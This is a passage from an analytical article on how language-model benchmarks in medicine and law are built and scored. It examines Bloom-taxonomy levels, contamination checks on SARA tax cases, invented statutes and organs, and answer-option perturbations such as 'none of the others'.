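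Part of the trouble was that some models didn't follow instructions. Two of the medical models scored 0.3 at the top level because they repeated their instructions or wrote irrelevant text. Some legal models similarly failed to follow LawBench's answer formats.

The kind of training text also matters. In *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small general models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on equal amounts of either textbook-style material or patient cases. The textbook-style material included textbook passages and exam questions that did not describe a patient. The cases came from exam questions about a patient and from MIMIC-III, an older collection of hospital records. In the records, the team hid everything doctors could not yet have known at that stage of the patient's stay.

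| Test (Qwen2.5-7B) | Before training | Textbook material | Patient cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Step 1 (basic science) | 50.2 | 55.7 | 55.4 |
| MedQA, Steps 2 and 3 (clinical) | 50.7 | 57.1 | 57.6 |
| MedMCQA questions with a patient | 59.6 | 67.2 | 71.6 |
| Main diagnosis, from records | 72 | 76 | 83 |
| Where the patient goes after discharge, from records | 15 | 26 | 52 |

Training on patient cases improved the model's examination knowledge about as much as training on textbooks did, and it helped far more with the records. Fan and colleagues think this is because a case repeats medical facts while showing how to use them. Their error counts fit this explanation. They attributed 229 of the model's wrong answers to missing knowledge before either kind of training, 195 after textbook training and 182 after case training. A mixture with only a quarter of its text from cases did as well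 as cases alone on the last two rows of the table.

The record-based tests favour the case-trained models, though, because the team built both the tests and much of the case material used for training from the same hospital records and hid information in the same way. The record-based scores are also all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 patients per task, so the difference between 76 and 83 could be chance. The difference between 26 and 52 is too large to be chance, and Llama3.1-8B showed a similar one (31 against 57). MultiCogEval's finding that medical training doesn't help at the top therefore probably reflects how those eight models were trained, and other training might do better.

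Thapa and colleagues tried to train reasoning more directly. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had already trained on medical questions with worked reasoning, and used their classifier to pick another 7,627 hard questions that it rated reasoning-heavy. For comparison, they made equally large sets of hard knowledge questions and random hard questions. Fine-tuning on worked answers to the reasoning set raised accuracy on reasoning-heavy test questions from 47.1 to 49.1 percent, while the knowledge set left it at 47.1. With reinforcement learning, all three sets raised the reasoning score to about 49 percent, and the reasoning set raised the knowledge score more (3.1 points) than the reasoning score (1.9 points).

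## Whether the levels form a ladder

Benchmark developers usually list recall, understanding and application in that order, but studies of students give little support to the idea that a solver has to manage each level before reaching the next. The order of models' scores on the three levels also changes from one subject to another. If the levels did form a ladder, a high application score would also be evidence of recall and understanding.

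### What a ladder predicts

American dietary guidelines advise men to have no more than two alcoholic drinks a day. One question might ask for the limit, which tests recall. Another might describe a man who drinks three beers every evening and ask what he should change, which tests application. Someone who has forgotten the limit would miss the first question but could still realise that three beers a night is too many. If the levels formed a ladder, anyone who missed the first question should also miss the second.

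The result that counts against a ladder is therefore a wrong answer on the lower question and a right answer on the higher one. With four levels there are 16 possible combinations of right and wrong answers, and only five fit a ladder: all wrong, or right up to some level and wrong above it. Lucky guesses will produce some of the other 11. The evidence against a ladder is strong only if

$$P(\text{higher right} \mid \text{lower wrong})$$

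is well above the chance of guessing the higher question correctly.

Average scores can't show whether the levels form a ladder, with each level depending on the one below. If 80 percent of students know the limit and 60 percent get the case right, the two results could still be unrelated, and then 12 percent of the students would miss the limit but get the case right. Testing for a ladder also requires questions that cover the same material at each level. LawBench's level averages mix different laws and scoring rules, and MultiCogEval's falling scores show only that its upper levels are harder.

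Students who are good at recall also tend to be good at analysis, but general ability could explain that even if the levels don't form a ladder. *A Causal Model Analysis of Bloom's Taxonomy* describes a stricter test. If the levels form a ladder, each should depend directly only on the one below it, so once we know how well students apply facts, their recall scores shouldn't help predict their analysis scores. The researchers also added general ability to their model to see how it changed the links between levels.

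Few studies have found that levels form a cumulative order. According to *Understanding Bloom's Revised Taxonomy in Biology Education*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, researchers found no strong support for a cumulative hierarchy in Bloom's taxonomy, which led to its revision. *Cumulative Ordering as Evidence of Construct Validity for Assessments of Developmental Attributes* describes three of the most complete examples of such an order, but calls examples rare and confined to the early literature.

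### Assigning examination questions to levels

Testing whether the levels form a ladder also requires people to agree on each question's level. *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education* gives two medical questions with their levels. The first asks for the most likely cause of acute pancreatitis in an obese 16-year-old girl, and the reviewers called it pure recall. The second asks how to treat a 68-year-old man with repeated gallbladder inflammation and a recent heart attack. The reviewers put it two levels higher because the student has to weigh the treatments.

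The first label is debatable. A student who has learned that gallstones often cause pancreatitis in obese patients only has to remember it. Another student might know separately that obesity makes gallstones more likely and that gallstones cause pancreatitis, and have to combine the two facts. The level depends on what the student already knows, which reviewers can't see from the question.

Reviewers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

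$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two reviewers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam*, two reviewers sorted statistics questions into three levels with a kappa of 0.67. In *The retention benefits of cumulative versus non-cumulative midterms in introductory biology*, two reviewers agreed on 88 percent of questions, a kappa of 0.81. They still needed a rule that "apply" questions counted as higher-order only if they took at least two steps of thinking.

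Agreement is lower when more reviewers have to agree. In *Associations between item characteristics and statistical performance*, three reviewers coded 173 paediatric questions and agreed unanimously on 67 percent of their judgements about subjective features, including the Bloom level. These results are good enough to describe an examination as a whole, but many individual labels remain uncertain.

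### Whether the level predicts difficulty

If the levels form a ladder, fewer students should answer a question correctly as its level rises, provided the material stays the same. Questions in the paediatric examinations did vary in difficulty, with the share of students who answered each one correctly ranging from 14 to 100 percent.

Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, looked for patterns behind such differences. They gave Claude Opus 5 a total of 836 questions from the USMLE and the licensing exam for American physician assistants, with data on how hard examinees had found each one, and asked it to describe what distinguished hard questions from easy ones.

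Its descriptions gave little weight to question length. In easy questions, all the clues pointed to one answer. In one, a patient has fever, chest pain that eases when he leans forward, and typical changes on a heart tracing, and the question asks which tissue is injured. The answer is the pericardium, the sac around the heart. In hard questions, some clues supported a wrong option, or several options were defensible.

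Recall questions could also be hard. One asks which part of a woman's medical history rules out a copper contraceptive coil. The answer is Wilson disease, which makes copper build up in the body, but her history also includes blood clots and an ectopic pregnancy, which look more alarming. The model gave this question as an example from the second-hardest fifth, because students rarely learn the fact. The question about which tissue was injured in the man with chest pain looks more like application, but it was among the easiest.

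USMLE questions got harder as examinees had to combine more clues. For the physician assistants' examination, however, the model's guidance was to ignore the apparent number of reasoning steps when judging difficulty.

These descriptions are hypotheses. A single model wrote them, and no medical educators checked them. They also didn't help Claude Opus 5 rank new questions by difficulty. On the USMLE, the correlation between its ranking and the real one was 0.44 both with and without its own description.

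### BloomQA: one scenario at four levels

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, came closer to a direct test of the ladder in models. Their benchmark, BloomQA, covers teaching, dietetics and caregiving. They took recommended practices from published guides, and GPT-4o-mini wrote short scenarios in which someone fails to follow one of them. Each scenario then became four multiple-choice questions with the same correct practice. For a teacher whose students quickly forget the material, the four versions look like this:

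- **Remember:** Which practice did the teacher violate? (Use retrieval practice to strengthen memory.)
- **Understand:** Which practice best explains the problem? (Without retrieval practice, students forgot key concepts.)
- **Apply:** What should the teacher do next time? (Start class with a short retrieval quiz.)
- **Analyze:** Which practice fits best compared with the others? (Retrieval practice improves memory but may take more grading.)

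Chen and colleagues tested eight models on 600 scenarios per subject. The table shows the models' average scores in percent. Guessing would get 25 percent in dietetics and 20 in the other two subjects.

| Subject | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 62 | 56 | 49 | 74 |
| Dietetics | 67 | 56 | 62 | 58 |
| Caregiving | 67 | 73 | 72 | 81 |

If the levels formed a ladder, scores would never rise from one level to the next. They do rise in all three subjects, and the hardest level is different in each. In teaching and caregiving, "analyze" was the easiest level.

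Chen and colleagues also found that models succeeded at higher levels 87 to 100 percent of the time after a success at a lower level, compared with 0 to 34 percent after a failure. This large gap could arise without a ladder, because the four questions share a scenario and a correct practice. A model will probably get all four right if it identifies the practice and all four wrong if it misidentifies it, whatever the order of the levels.

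These rates also can't be question-by-question rates within each subject. In teaching, the models got 62 percent of "remember" questions right and 49 percent of "apply" questions, so at most 78 percent of the successes on "remember" could have come with a success on "apply". In caregiving, at least 42 percent of the failures on "remember" must have come with a success on "analyze". Chen and colleagues may have pooled the subjects, or counted success over a whole practice instead of a single question.

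The direction of the links between levels gives mixed evidence for a ladder. After succeeding at one level, models were more likely to succeed at a lower level than at a higher one, as a ladder predicts. After failing at one level, however, they were more likely to succeed at a higher level than at a lower one, the opposite of what a ladder predicts.

A bigger problem is that rewording the options may not change the level being tested. Even the "remember" version requires the model to read a scenario and work out what went wrong, which is closer to application. The "analyze" options add the advantages and drawbacks of each practice, which may make the right one easier to recognise. BloomQA is therefore good evidence that the wording of options affects scores, but weak evidence about whether models can apply rules they don't remember. Testing that would require a plain recall question about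 each practice, such as the one about the drinks limit.

### Scores on general benchmarks

*LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) concluded that models do better at the lower levels. Huber and Niklaus sorted 43 tasks from widely used benchmarks and found one at "remember", 11 at "understand", 15 at "apply", 16 at "analyze" and none at the two highest levels. GPT-4 scored 99 percent on "remember", 89 on "understand", 93 on "apply" and 76 on "analyze".

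The "remember" score comes from a single object-counting task. One item lists broccoli, garlic, potatoes and other vegetables and asks how many there are. The model needs to recall little beyond what counts as a vegetable, so the task barely tests recall. Without it, the levels no longer form a ladder, because GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 all scored higher on "apply" than on "understand". All three scored lower on "analyze" than on either, but the 16 "analyze" tasks involve different material and may be harder for other reasons.

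The labels are also uncertain. Two computer scientists assigned them, and their labels agreed fairly well with those of four language models (an average kappa of 0.63, weighted to give partial credit for near misses). Huber and Niklaus also trained a classifier on 21,380 learning objectives. It identified the levels of new objectives very accurately, but its agreement with people and models on the benchmark tasks was never above 0.04. A method that works on learning objectives may therefore fail on test questions.

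### Looking for Bloom levels inside models

Even if scores don't form a ladder, a model might represent the levels internally. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, tested this with 1,128 educational questions, 188 for each of Bloom's six levels. They ran the questions through four small open models and recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations for each level and picks the level with the highest sum.

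The probes identified the level of about 90 percent of questions they hadn't seen in training, compared with 17 percent by chance. Much of this accuracy could come from wording, since "define" suggests recall and "design" suggests creation. A classifier that used only the words in the question got 73 percent right. The probes' mistakes were mostly between neighbouring levels, which Raimondi and Gabbrielli take as a sign that the model represents the order of the levels. The main exception was confusion between "apply" and "create", perhaps because questions at both levels often use direct instructions.

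This is fairly good evidence that the activations contain more information about the type of question than a word count. It isn't evidence of a ladder of abilities, because Raimondi and Gabbrielli didn't test whether the models could answer the questions. A law student can distinguish a request to recite a statute from a request to sentence a defendant without being able to do either.

They also pushed one model's activations towards the average for "create" questions. The probe then placed the questions 1 to 1.5 levels higher, but this was likely in any case, because the push followed the same differences between levels that the probe had learned. Some of the model's answers also became more analytical, but stronger pushes made it repeat words.

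Models are much worse at naming the levels themselves. In *BloomEval*, Duan, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to identify the level of each of 1,000 mathematics problems, and the best got 48 percent right without examples. Duan and colleagues also labeled each step of a model's reasoning with a level and treated skipped levels as flaws. Their method assumes that good reasoning climbs through the levels, so it can't test whether that is true. An expert may skip a level because a short proof doesn't need it.

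### Levels as a checklist

Even if the levels have no order, they can still be useful for checking what a test covers. In the statistics examination, 51 percent of the questions tested knowledge, 21 percent comprehension and 28 percent application. A lecturer who wants more application questions can use these figures even if application is no harder than knowledge. Huber and Niklaus's finding that no task required models to evaluate or create anything is useful in the same way. Li and colleagues treat LexEval's levels this way, since they don't expect models to learn them in order.

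A checklist needs reasonably consistent labels. *From Remembering to Metacognition* (Zhang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) also sorted popular benchmarks by level, including several that Huber and Niklaus had used. Zhang and colleagues found that remembering and understanding dominated the mathematics, coding and commonsense sets, while Huber and Niklaus put most of their tasks at "apply" or "analyze". Zhang and colleagues report more than 90 percent agreement between their labels and those of human experts, but they counted labels one level apart as a match. Two people choosing among six levels at random would match 44 percent of the time under that rule. If nearly all the questions belong to two neighbouring levels, almost any label from those two would count as a match.

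Broad gaps in what a benchmark tests are easier to establish than the exact percentage of questions at each level. A multiple-choice test never requires a model to draft a contract, wherever the border between "understand" and "apply" lies. An equal split across levels doesn't guarantee good coverage. A quarter of BloomQA's questions are at each level, but none simply asks what a guideline recommends.

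## Experiments that tell remembered rules from applied rules

A model that picks *Chlamydia trachomatis* for the young man with painful urination may have applied its knowledge of infections to his case. It may also have seen the question and its answer in training, or relied on a cue in the answer options. The score is the same in all three cases, and labelling the question "application" doesn't show which one occurred, because the label describes how the question writer hoped it would be solved.

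Testers can separate these explanations only by changing the test material. In an unseen-rule test, they supply a rule or fact that no model can have memorised. In a perturbation test, they change an existing question in a way that shouldn't make it harder for a competent solver, and measure how far the score falls. Law is the easier field to start with, because the text of a statute can completely determine an answer.

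### Tax questions with the law supplied

SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment, consists of nine sections of the US federal tax code and 376 short invented cases about taxpayers. In 276 of the cases, the model decides whether a statement follows from the law and the facts. In the other 100, it works out how much tax someone owes. The developers edited the sections to remove ambiguity and translated the law and the cases by hand into Prolog, a programming language for logic. Holzenberger and Van Durme (2021) report in *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* that the resulting program solves the task perfectly. The supplied text therefore determines the answer, whereas the article supplied in LawBench's sentencing tasks left a wide range of possible prison terms.

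A model given the text of a law shouldn't need to remember it. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, tested this by asking GPT-3 100 yes-or-no questions with and without the relevant section in the prompt. When the prompt had no solved examples, GPT-3 got 71 right with the section and 38 without it. With ten solved examples, it got 57 right either way.

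GPT-3 also knew something about these particular laws. Given only the text of the nine SARA sections, it correctly named eight of them by number, but it did so for only 13 percent of 530 random sections from the whole US Code. Its memory was unreliable, though. In one case without the statute, it placed siblings under section 152(d)(2)(A), which covers children, instead of 152(d)(2)(B).

GPT-3 made a similar mistake with the statute in its prompt. Alice had married Bob's father, and the question was whether she was related to Bob under the line covering a "father or mother". GPT-3 correctly worked out that Alice was Bob's stepmother but then answered yes, although the statute lists stepmothers on a separate line. It may have misread the list, or a partly remembered version of the law may have interfered. SARA can't show which, because it uses real law that GPT-3 may have seen in training.

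### Statutes made of nonsense words

To remove memory altogether, Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote a program that generates statutes out of invented words. In one of them, section 1001 has three parts:

- (a) a "rolang" is any soultratessly or any parkinse;
- (b) a "soultratessly" is any oxideney or any chastiles;
- (c) a "parkinse" is any portle or any frestes.

In one question about a statute written with invented terms, Alexis is a portle, and GPT-3 had to decide whether section 1001(b) applies to her. It does not, because (b) covers only oxideneys and chastiles. Alexis is a parkinse under (c), which makes her a rolang under (a). GPT-3 restated all three definitions correctly but then answered that (b) applied.

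Two numbers set the size of such a statute. The width $w$ is how many alternatives each definition lists, and the depth $d$ is how many definitions separate the lowest terms from the top one. The number of definitions is then

$$1 + w + w^2 + \dots + w^{d-1} = \frac{w^d - 1}{w - 1}$$

The rolang statute is 2 wide and 2 deep, so it has three definitions. A statute 3 wide and 3 deep has 13 definitions and 27 terms at the bottom. The answer to half the questions is "yes", so guessing gets 50 percent.

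| Width | Depth | Definitions | GPT-3, no examples (%) | GPT-3, two solved examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 78 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 70 | 98 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 69 | 97 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 75 | 87 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 75 | 81 |

GPT-3's scores without solved examples probably understate what it could do. In 2,204 of its 2,272 errors on statutes with invented words, it wrongly answered that a section applied. Everyone in these questions falls under some part of section 1001, and GPT-3 seems to have answered yes on that basis. Two solved examples, one with each answer, almost eliminated these errors on the smaller statutes. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the question. On the smallest statutes, it was 77 percent for "Is section 1001(b) applicable to Alexis?" and 52 percent for "Is Alexis a rolang as per section 1001(b)?"

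The fall from 100 to 81 percent in the last column is better evidence of a real limit, because by then GPT-3 had been shown what the question meant. The unfamiliar words don't seem to be the cause, because statutes built from codes such as "m55" gave similar scores. Plain numbered sentences with the same content also gave similar scores, which suggests that the legal layout wasn't the cause either.

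A nonsense statute rules out memory and most guessing, but it tests a narrow kind of application because it has no exceptions, vague terms or sums. A model that scores 100 percent can follow a chain of definitions, as lawyers must, but it might still be unable to decide whether Zhang's courtyard is part of his residence.

### Reasoning models on the same tax questions

GPT-3's scores are now history. On SARA's yes-or-no questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.8 percent in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (2025), and Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.9 percent in tests by Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*

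The tax calculations are harder, and their answers can rarely be guessed. A program that always answers "$0" gets 5 of the 100 right. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, counted an answer as correct only if it matched the true tax to the nearest dollar. GPT-5 got 76 right. DeepSeek-R1 got 74, while its base model, DeepSeek-V3, got 22. Training a model to reason at length therefore helps a great deal with applying a supplied rule, at least when the rule takes several steps of arithmetic. Kordjamshidi and colleagues later recorded 82 percent for GPT-5.1.

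Another experiment separates reading the facts from applying the rule. The language model only translates the case into Prolog, and an ordinary program applies a hand-written version of the law. GPT-4o's score on the calculations rose from 10 to 82 percent, so it had evidently understood the cases well enough but failed to work through the rules. GPT-5.1 gained only one percentage point, so it had little left to gain from handing over the calculation.

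Translation lowered scores on the yes-or-no questions, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 94.9 to 86.8 percent. Many of these questions depend on family relationships or dates and need no calculation, but the model still has to fit every fact into the program's fixed vocabulary.

### Looking for memorised items

A model might score well on SARA because it remembers the cases, which have been on the internet since 2020. The simplest check is to ask the model. GPT-3 wrongly described SARA as a multiple-choice test for law students and lawyers. Shown 20 SARA cases and asked where each came from, it never named the dataset and most often suggested the tax authority's website. This is weak evidence that GPT-3 hadn't seen the cases, since a model can learn from a text without being able to name its source.

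Kordjamshidi and colleagues used a more careful method, a contamination quiz:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrites each SARA case four times, changing a few words but not the meaning.
2. The tested model sees the four rewrites and a fifth option, "none of the above", and picks the one that appears in SARA. None of them does, so its choices reveal which positions it favours by habit.
3. The testers replace one rewrite with the real SARA text, in a position that the model rarely chooses, and run the quiz again.

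They then correct for the model's habit of favoring certain positions with Cohen's kappa, which reviewers use to allow for chance agreement. The formula is $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is how often the model picks the real text and $p_e$ is how often it picked that position when no real text was there. If a model picks the real text 80 percent of the time from a position it otherwise chose 10 percent of the time, $\kappa$ is (0.8 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.78.

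The estimates were 90 to 92 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 67 to 73 percent for GPT-5.2, 47 to 57 percent for GPT-5.1 and 25 to 29 percent for GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest yes-or-no score. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination has substantially inflated reported performance.

However, the quiz may overstate contamination. All the rewrites derive from the original, so the original probably resembles each of them more than they resemble one another. A model that reads carefully could use this to pick out the original without having seen it before, and newer models read more carefully. A model can also recognise a case without remembering its answer. Claude Opus 4 recognised more of the cases than GPT-5.1 did (60 to 63 percent) but got only 49 percent of the calculations right, against GPT-5.1's 82 percent.

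### Changing the law or the facts

A direct way to test whether a model relies on memory is to make the remembered answer wrong. Kordjamshidi and colleagues did this in SARA+, a set of altered versions of SARA. One version changed numbers in the statutes, such as amounts and dates, and left the cases alone. Another kept the real law and changed the figures in each case by up to 30 percent, and a third combined both changes. The Prolog program then computed the new correct answers. Because the altered law exists nowhere outside the test, it also tests whether a model can apply unseen rules, and is more demanding than the nonsense statutes.

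The table gives the share of tax amounts that the models calculated exactly, with the law in the prompt.

| Model | Original (%) | Law changed (%) | Facts changed (%) | Both changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 77 | 76 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 75 | 74 | 73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 77 | 72 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 66 | 61 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Average of all 12 models | 58 | 56 | 53 | 50 |

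The table seems to show a milder effect than the sharp drop Kordjamshidi and colleagues describe. Changing the law alone lowered scores by two points on average, and each score rests on about 100 cases, which gives a margin of error of roughly eight points. A model that had memorised the old amounts would have repeated them and failed. GPT-5 got 77 percent right under tax rules that nobody had ever enacted, which is good evidence that it applies the rule it is given.

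Scores fall further when both the law and the facts change, but the size of the fall doesn't track the contamination estimates. Gemini 3 Pro, which recognised nine in ten of the cases, lost eight points, while GPT-5.1, which recognised about half, lost 16. Perhaps the new figures make the arithmetic harder.

Accuracy drops more on yes-or-no questions that involve numbers, from an average of 93 percent on the original questions to 83 percent when either the law or the facts change and 78 percent when both do. GPT-5 fell from 98 percent to 73. Memory may explain some of the drop, but the altered questions may also be harder. When the testers changed the facts, they created false statements by shifting the true tax by 1 to 5 percent. If Alice owes $14,000, the false statement might say $14,300, and a model that gets the total slightly wrong can't tell the two apart.

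The scores on these altered questions are also surprisingly similar. With only the law changed, all 12 models scored between 80 and 85 percent, although GPT-4o rarely calculates a tax bill correctly and GPT-5 usually does. GPT-4o scored 80 to 81 percent whatever had changed. Something in the questions, possibly the answer key, seems to hold every model to about the same level. GPT-5.2 altered the wording of the law and the program together. People checked the new rules, but any mismatch between the wording and the program would cause correct answers to be marked wrong. It would also inflate the score of the set-up in which the program applies the law, because the same program wrote the key. That set-up scored about as well on the altered questions as on the originals.

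Rewording the cases without changing any numbers made almost no difference. GPT-5 scored 90 percent before and after.

SARA has only a few hundred hand-made cases, and each published test makes it more likely that later models have seen them. *OpenExempt* (2026) therefore presents a framework that generates statutory reasoning tasks on demand, so that testers can replace tasks they suspect models have seen.

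### An organ that does not exist

Changing a fact is harder in medicine than in tax law, where a question still makes sense with a different rate. A medical question in which insulin raises blood sugar is wrong. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) instead tests models on an invented gland, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of the gland and its hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from it in the style of the USMLE. Together they wrote 488 questions in English, which they translated into French.

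The tested models never saw the textbooks, so they could neither remember the facts nor apply them, yet they averaged 63.8 percent. Two physicians who had each taken at least one part of the USMLE in the previous five years answered 100 of the English questions. Both scored 27 percent, about what guessing would give, and both reported that they had mostly guessed.

To find the source of the models' marks, the team removed the question and showed DeepSeek-V3 only the four options. It got 46.5 percent right, compared with 70.1 percent when it saw the full question. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the options alone supplied about 21 of the 45 points that DeepSeek-V3 gained over chance. In its written reasoning, it remarked that very specific answers tend to be right in exams and that one option looked the most carefully constructed. It also borrowed from real medicine, sometimes successfully,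 for instance by assuming that an autoimmune disease of the Glianorex would behave like other autoimmune diseases.

The remaining 24 points came from having the question as well, and they are harder to interpret. A question may repeat a word from the right option, or describe symptoms that fit one treatment better than another on general grounds. Choosing a treatment by such a fit is a kind of reasoning, and a doctor facing an unfamiliar disease would do the same.

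Subtracting 64, or even 46, from a MedQA score would not give the "real" knowledge in it, because language models wrote every Glianorex question, including the wrong options. They may leave traces that other language models pick up and doctors don't, which professional examiners try hard to avoid. Griot and colleagues repeated the experiment with two question-writing models to guard against the quirks of either one, but both were language models.

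They also found that models with higher MedQA scores did better on the Glianorex questions, with MedQA scores accounting for about 60 percent of the variation ($R^2 = 0.595$). They suggest that progress on medical benchmarks may partly reflect better pattern spotting. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit the explanation that larger models are better at nearly everything. The experiment does show that a model can score well on a multiple-choice medical test with no knowledge of the subject. Using the Glianorex to test application would also require giving the models the textbook and measuring how much they improve.

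### Replacing the right answer

If models rely on the answer options, changing those options should lower their scores. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025). They took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked whether the new option was correct, 68 questions remained. Six models answered the original and changed versions of each, writing out their reasoning.

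| Model | Original (%) | Correct option replaced (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.7 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.7 | 38.2 |

These figures come from the article's table. The article's text gives the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o in a different order, so those three rows may be swapped. The estimates are also rough because they are based on 68 questions. The 95 percent interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 points.

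Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons would keep its score, because the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions. That premise is doubtful because many medical questions ask for the *best* next step or the *most likely* diagnosis, which a solver can find by comparing the options. Once the best option is gone, the solver has to make a finer judgement about whether the runner-up is acceptable or wrong. The clinician's check removed nearly a third of the questions, presumably because another option had become defensible in many of them.

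People find this format harder too. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an education study in which average student scores fell from 61 to 42 percent when "none of the above" was the right answer. That drop is larger than DeepSeek-R1's or o3-mini's and smaller than the other four models'. The students and the subject were different, so the comparison shows only that a sizeable drop is compatible with ordinary human reasoning.

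Tam and colleagues also tested 28 models on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and scores fell by 30 to 50 percent when "none of the above" was the correct answer. The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. A solver can work out the answer to a mathematics problem and then see that it is missing, while a business ethics question may only be answerable by comparing the options. Medicine has questions of both kinds.

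Their fine-tuning experiment makes the format look even more important. They trained Llama 3 8B on questions with a "none of the above" option, and its accuracy when that option was correct doubled from 28.5 to 57.7 percent. Its accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed (63.2 against 63.6 percent), so the model had not learned more about the subjects, and much of its original failure must have come from the format. Part of the gain came from the model simply picking the option more often, since it also did so when the option was wrong.

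This willingness to choose "none of the above" makes the medical results harder to interpret, because the replacement option was the right answer to all 68 changed questions. A model that always chose it would score 100 percent. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports that in one set-up, where "none of the above" was right 25 percent of the time, reasoning models chose it 56 percent of the time and other models 30 percent. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models in the medical study, may owe some of their apparent robustness to this habit. Including questions where the replacement option was wrong would have shown whether they did.

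The opposite habit, avoiding "none of the others", could explain the worst results. *None of the Others* (2025), which introduced the technique, found relative drops of 10 to 92.5 percent, and some models did worse than guessing. It attributes these results mainly to memorisation, but also suggests that models have learned that "none of the others" is rarely the right answer. A model can have this habit without remembering the particular question. MultiCogEval's recast items had the same problem, because a tendency to answer yes could pull a score down to chance.

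Shuffling the options is a gentler change, but it detects less. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) argues that a memorised answer should survive a shuffle, so a drop in the score suggests sensitivity to layout. This is right if the model remembers the wording of the answer, but a model that remembers only the letter will also score lower after a shuffle. One tested model chose option A for 46 percent of the questions, though A was correct for only 32 percent, so its score depended partly on the position of the right answer.

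### Two notes that differ by one sentence

Medical error detection tests have no answer options. The model reads a clinical note and decides whether it contains a mistake, such as the wrong organism named as the cause of an infection. Benchmark developers usually make the faulty notes by inserting an error into a correct one, so most notes come in pairs that differ by a single sentence. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, used such pairs to test 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The models received one note at a time, and a pair counted as a success only if the model flagged the faulty note and cleared the correct one.

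This scoring removes the reward for a habit. Suppose that half the notes contain errors and a model answers "error" every time. It finds every error, and half its alarms are right, so its F-score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = 0.67$$

which looks respectable. Its share of pairs with both notes right is zero. On the main English set, the three models with the highest F-scores had the three lowest pair scores, between 4.5 and 5.9 percent.

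Guessing at random on each note gets both notes right in 25 percent of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models scored below that on average, and the best, Qwen 3-32B, reached 28.0 percent. Four of the five models with medical training beat a general model of the same size. For example, MedGemma 27B scored 23.1 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for Gemma 3-27B.

"Below chance" makes the models sound worse than they are. Let $b$ be the share of pairs with both notes right, $r$ the share with both exactly reversed and $e$ the share with both flagged. The model flags $b + e$ of the faulty notes and $r + e$ of the correct ones, so

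$$b - r = (\text{share of faulty notes flagged}) - (\text{share of correct notes flagged})$$

A model that guessed at random would flag faulty and correct notes equally often. Qwen 3-32B flagged 69.4 percent of faulty notes and 48.6 percent of correct ones, a difference of about 21 points. It usually gave both notes in a pair the same verdict, but when the verdicts differed, it was right about four times as often as it was wrong (28 percent of pairs against about 7 percent). Gemma 3-4B, the lowest-scoring model, flagged 94 percent of faulty notes and 93 percent of correct ones, so it showed almost no ability to tell them apart.

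When a model flagged both notes of a pair in the main English set, the evidence it quoted from the faulty note included the sentence with the error in about 70 percent of cases. In those cases, the model had found the relevant sentence but misjudged its counterpart in the other note. The verdicts were also unstable. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36 percent of the Chinese notes and 69 percent of the Japanese ones. On at least one test set, seven of the 15 models went from mostly flagging errors to mostly clearing notes when the prompt advised caution.

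Most of these models are small, and none has more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model in the study, got both notes right in 42.3 percent of the main English pairs, compared with 24.3 percent for the best open model. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) tests larger systems, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only on single notes.

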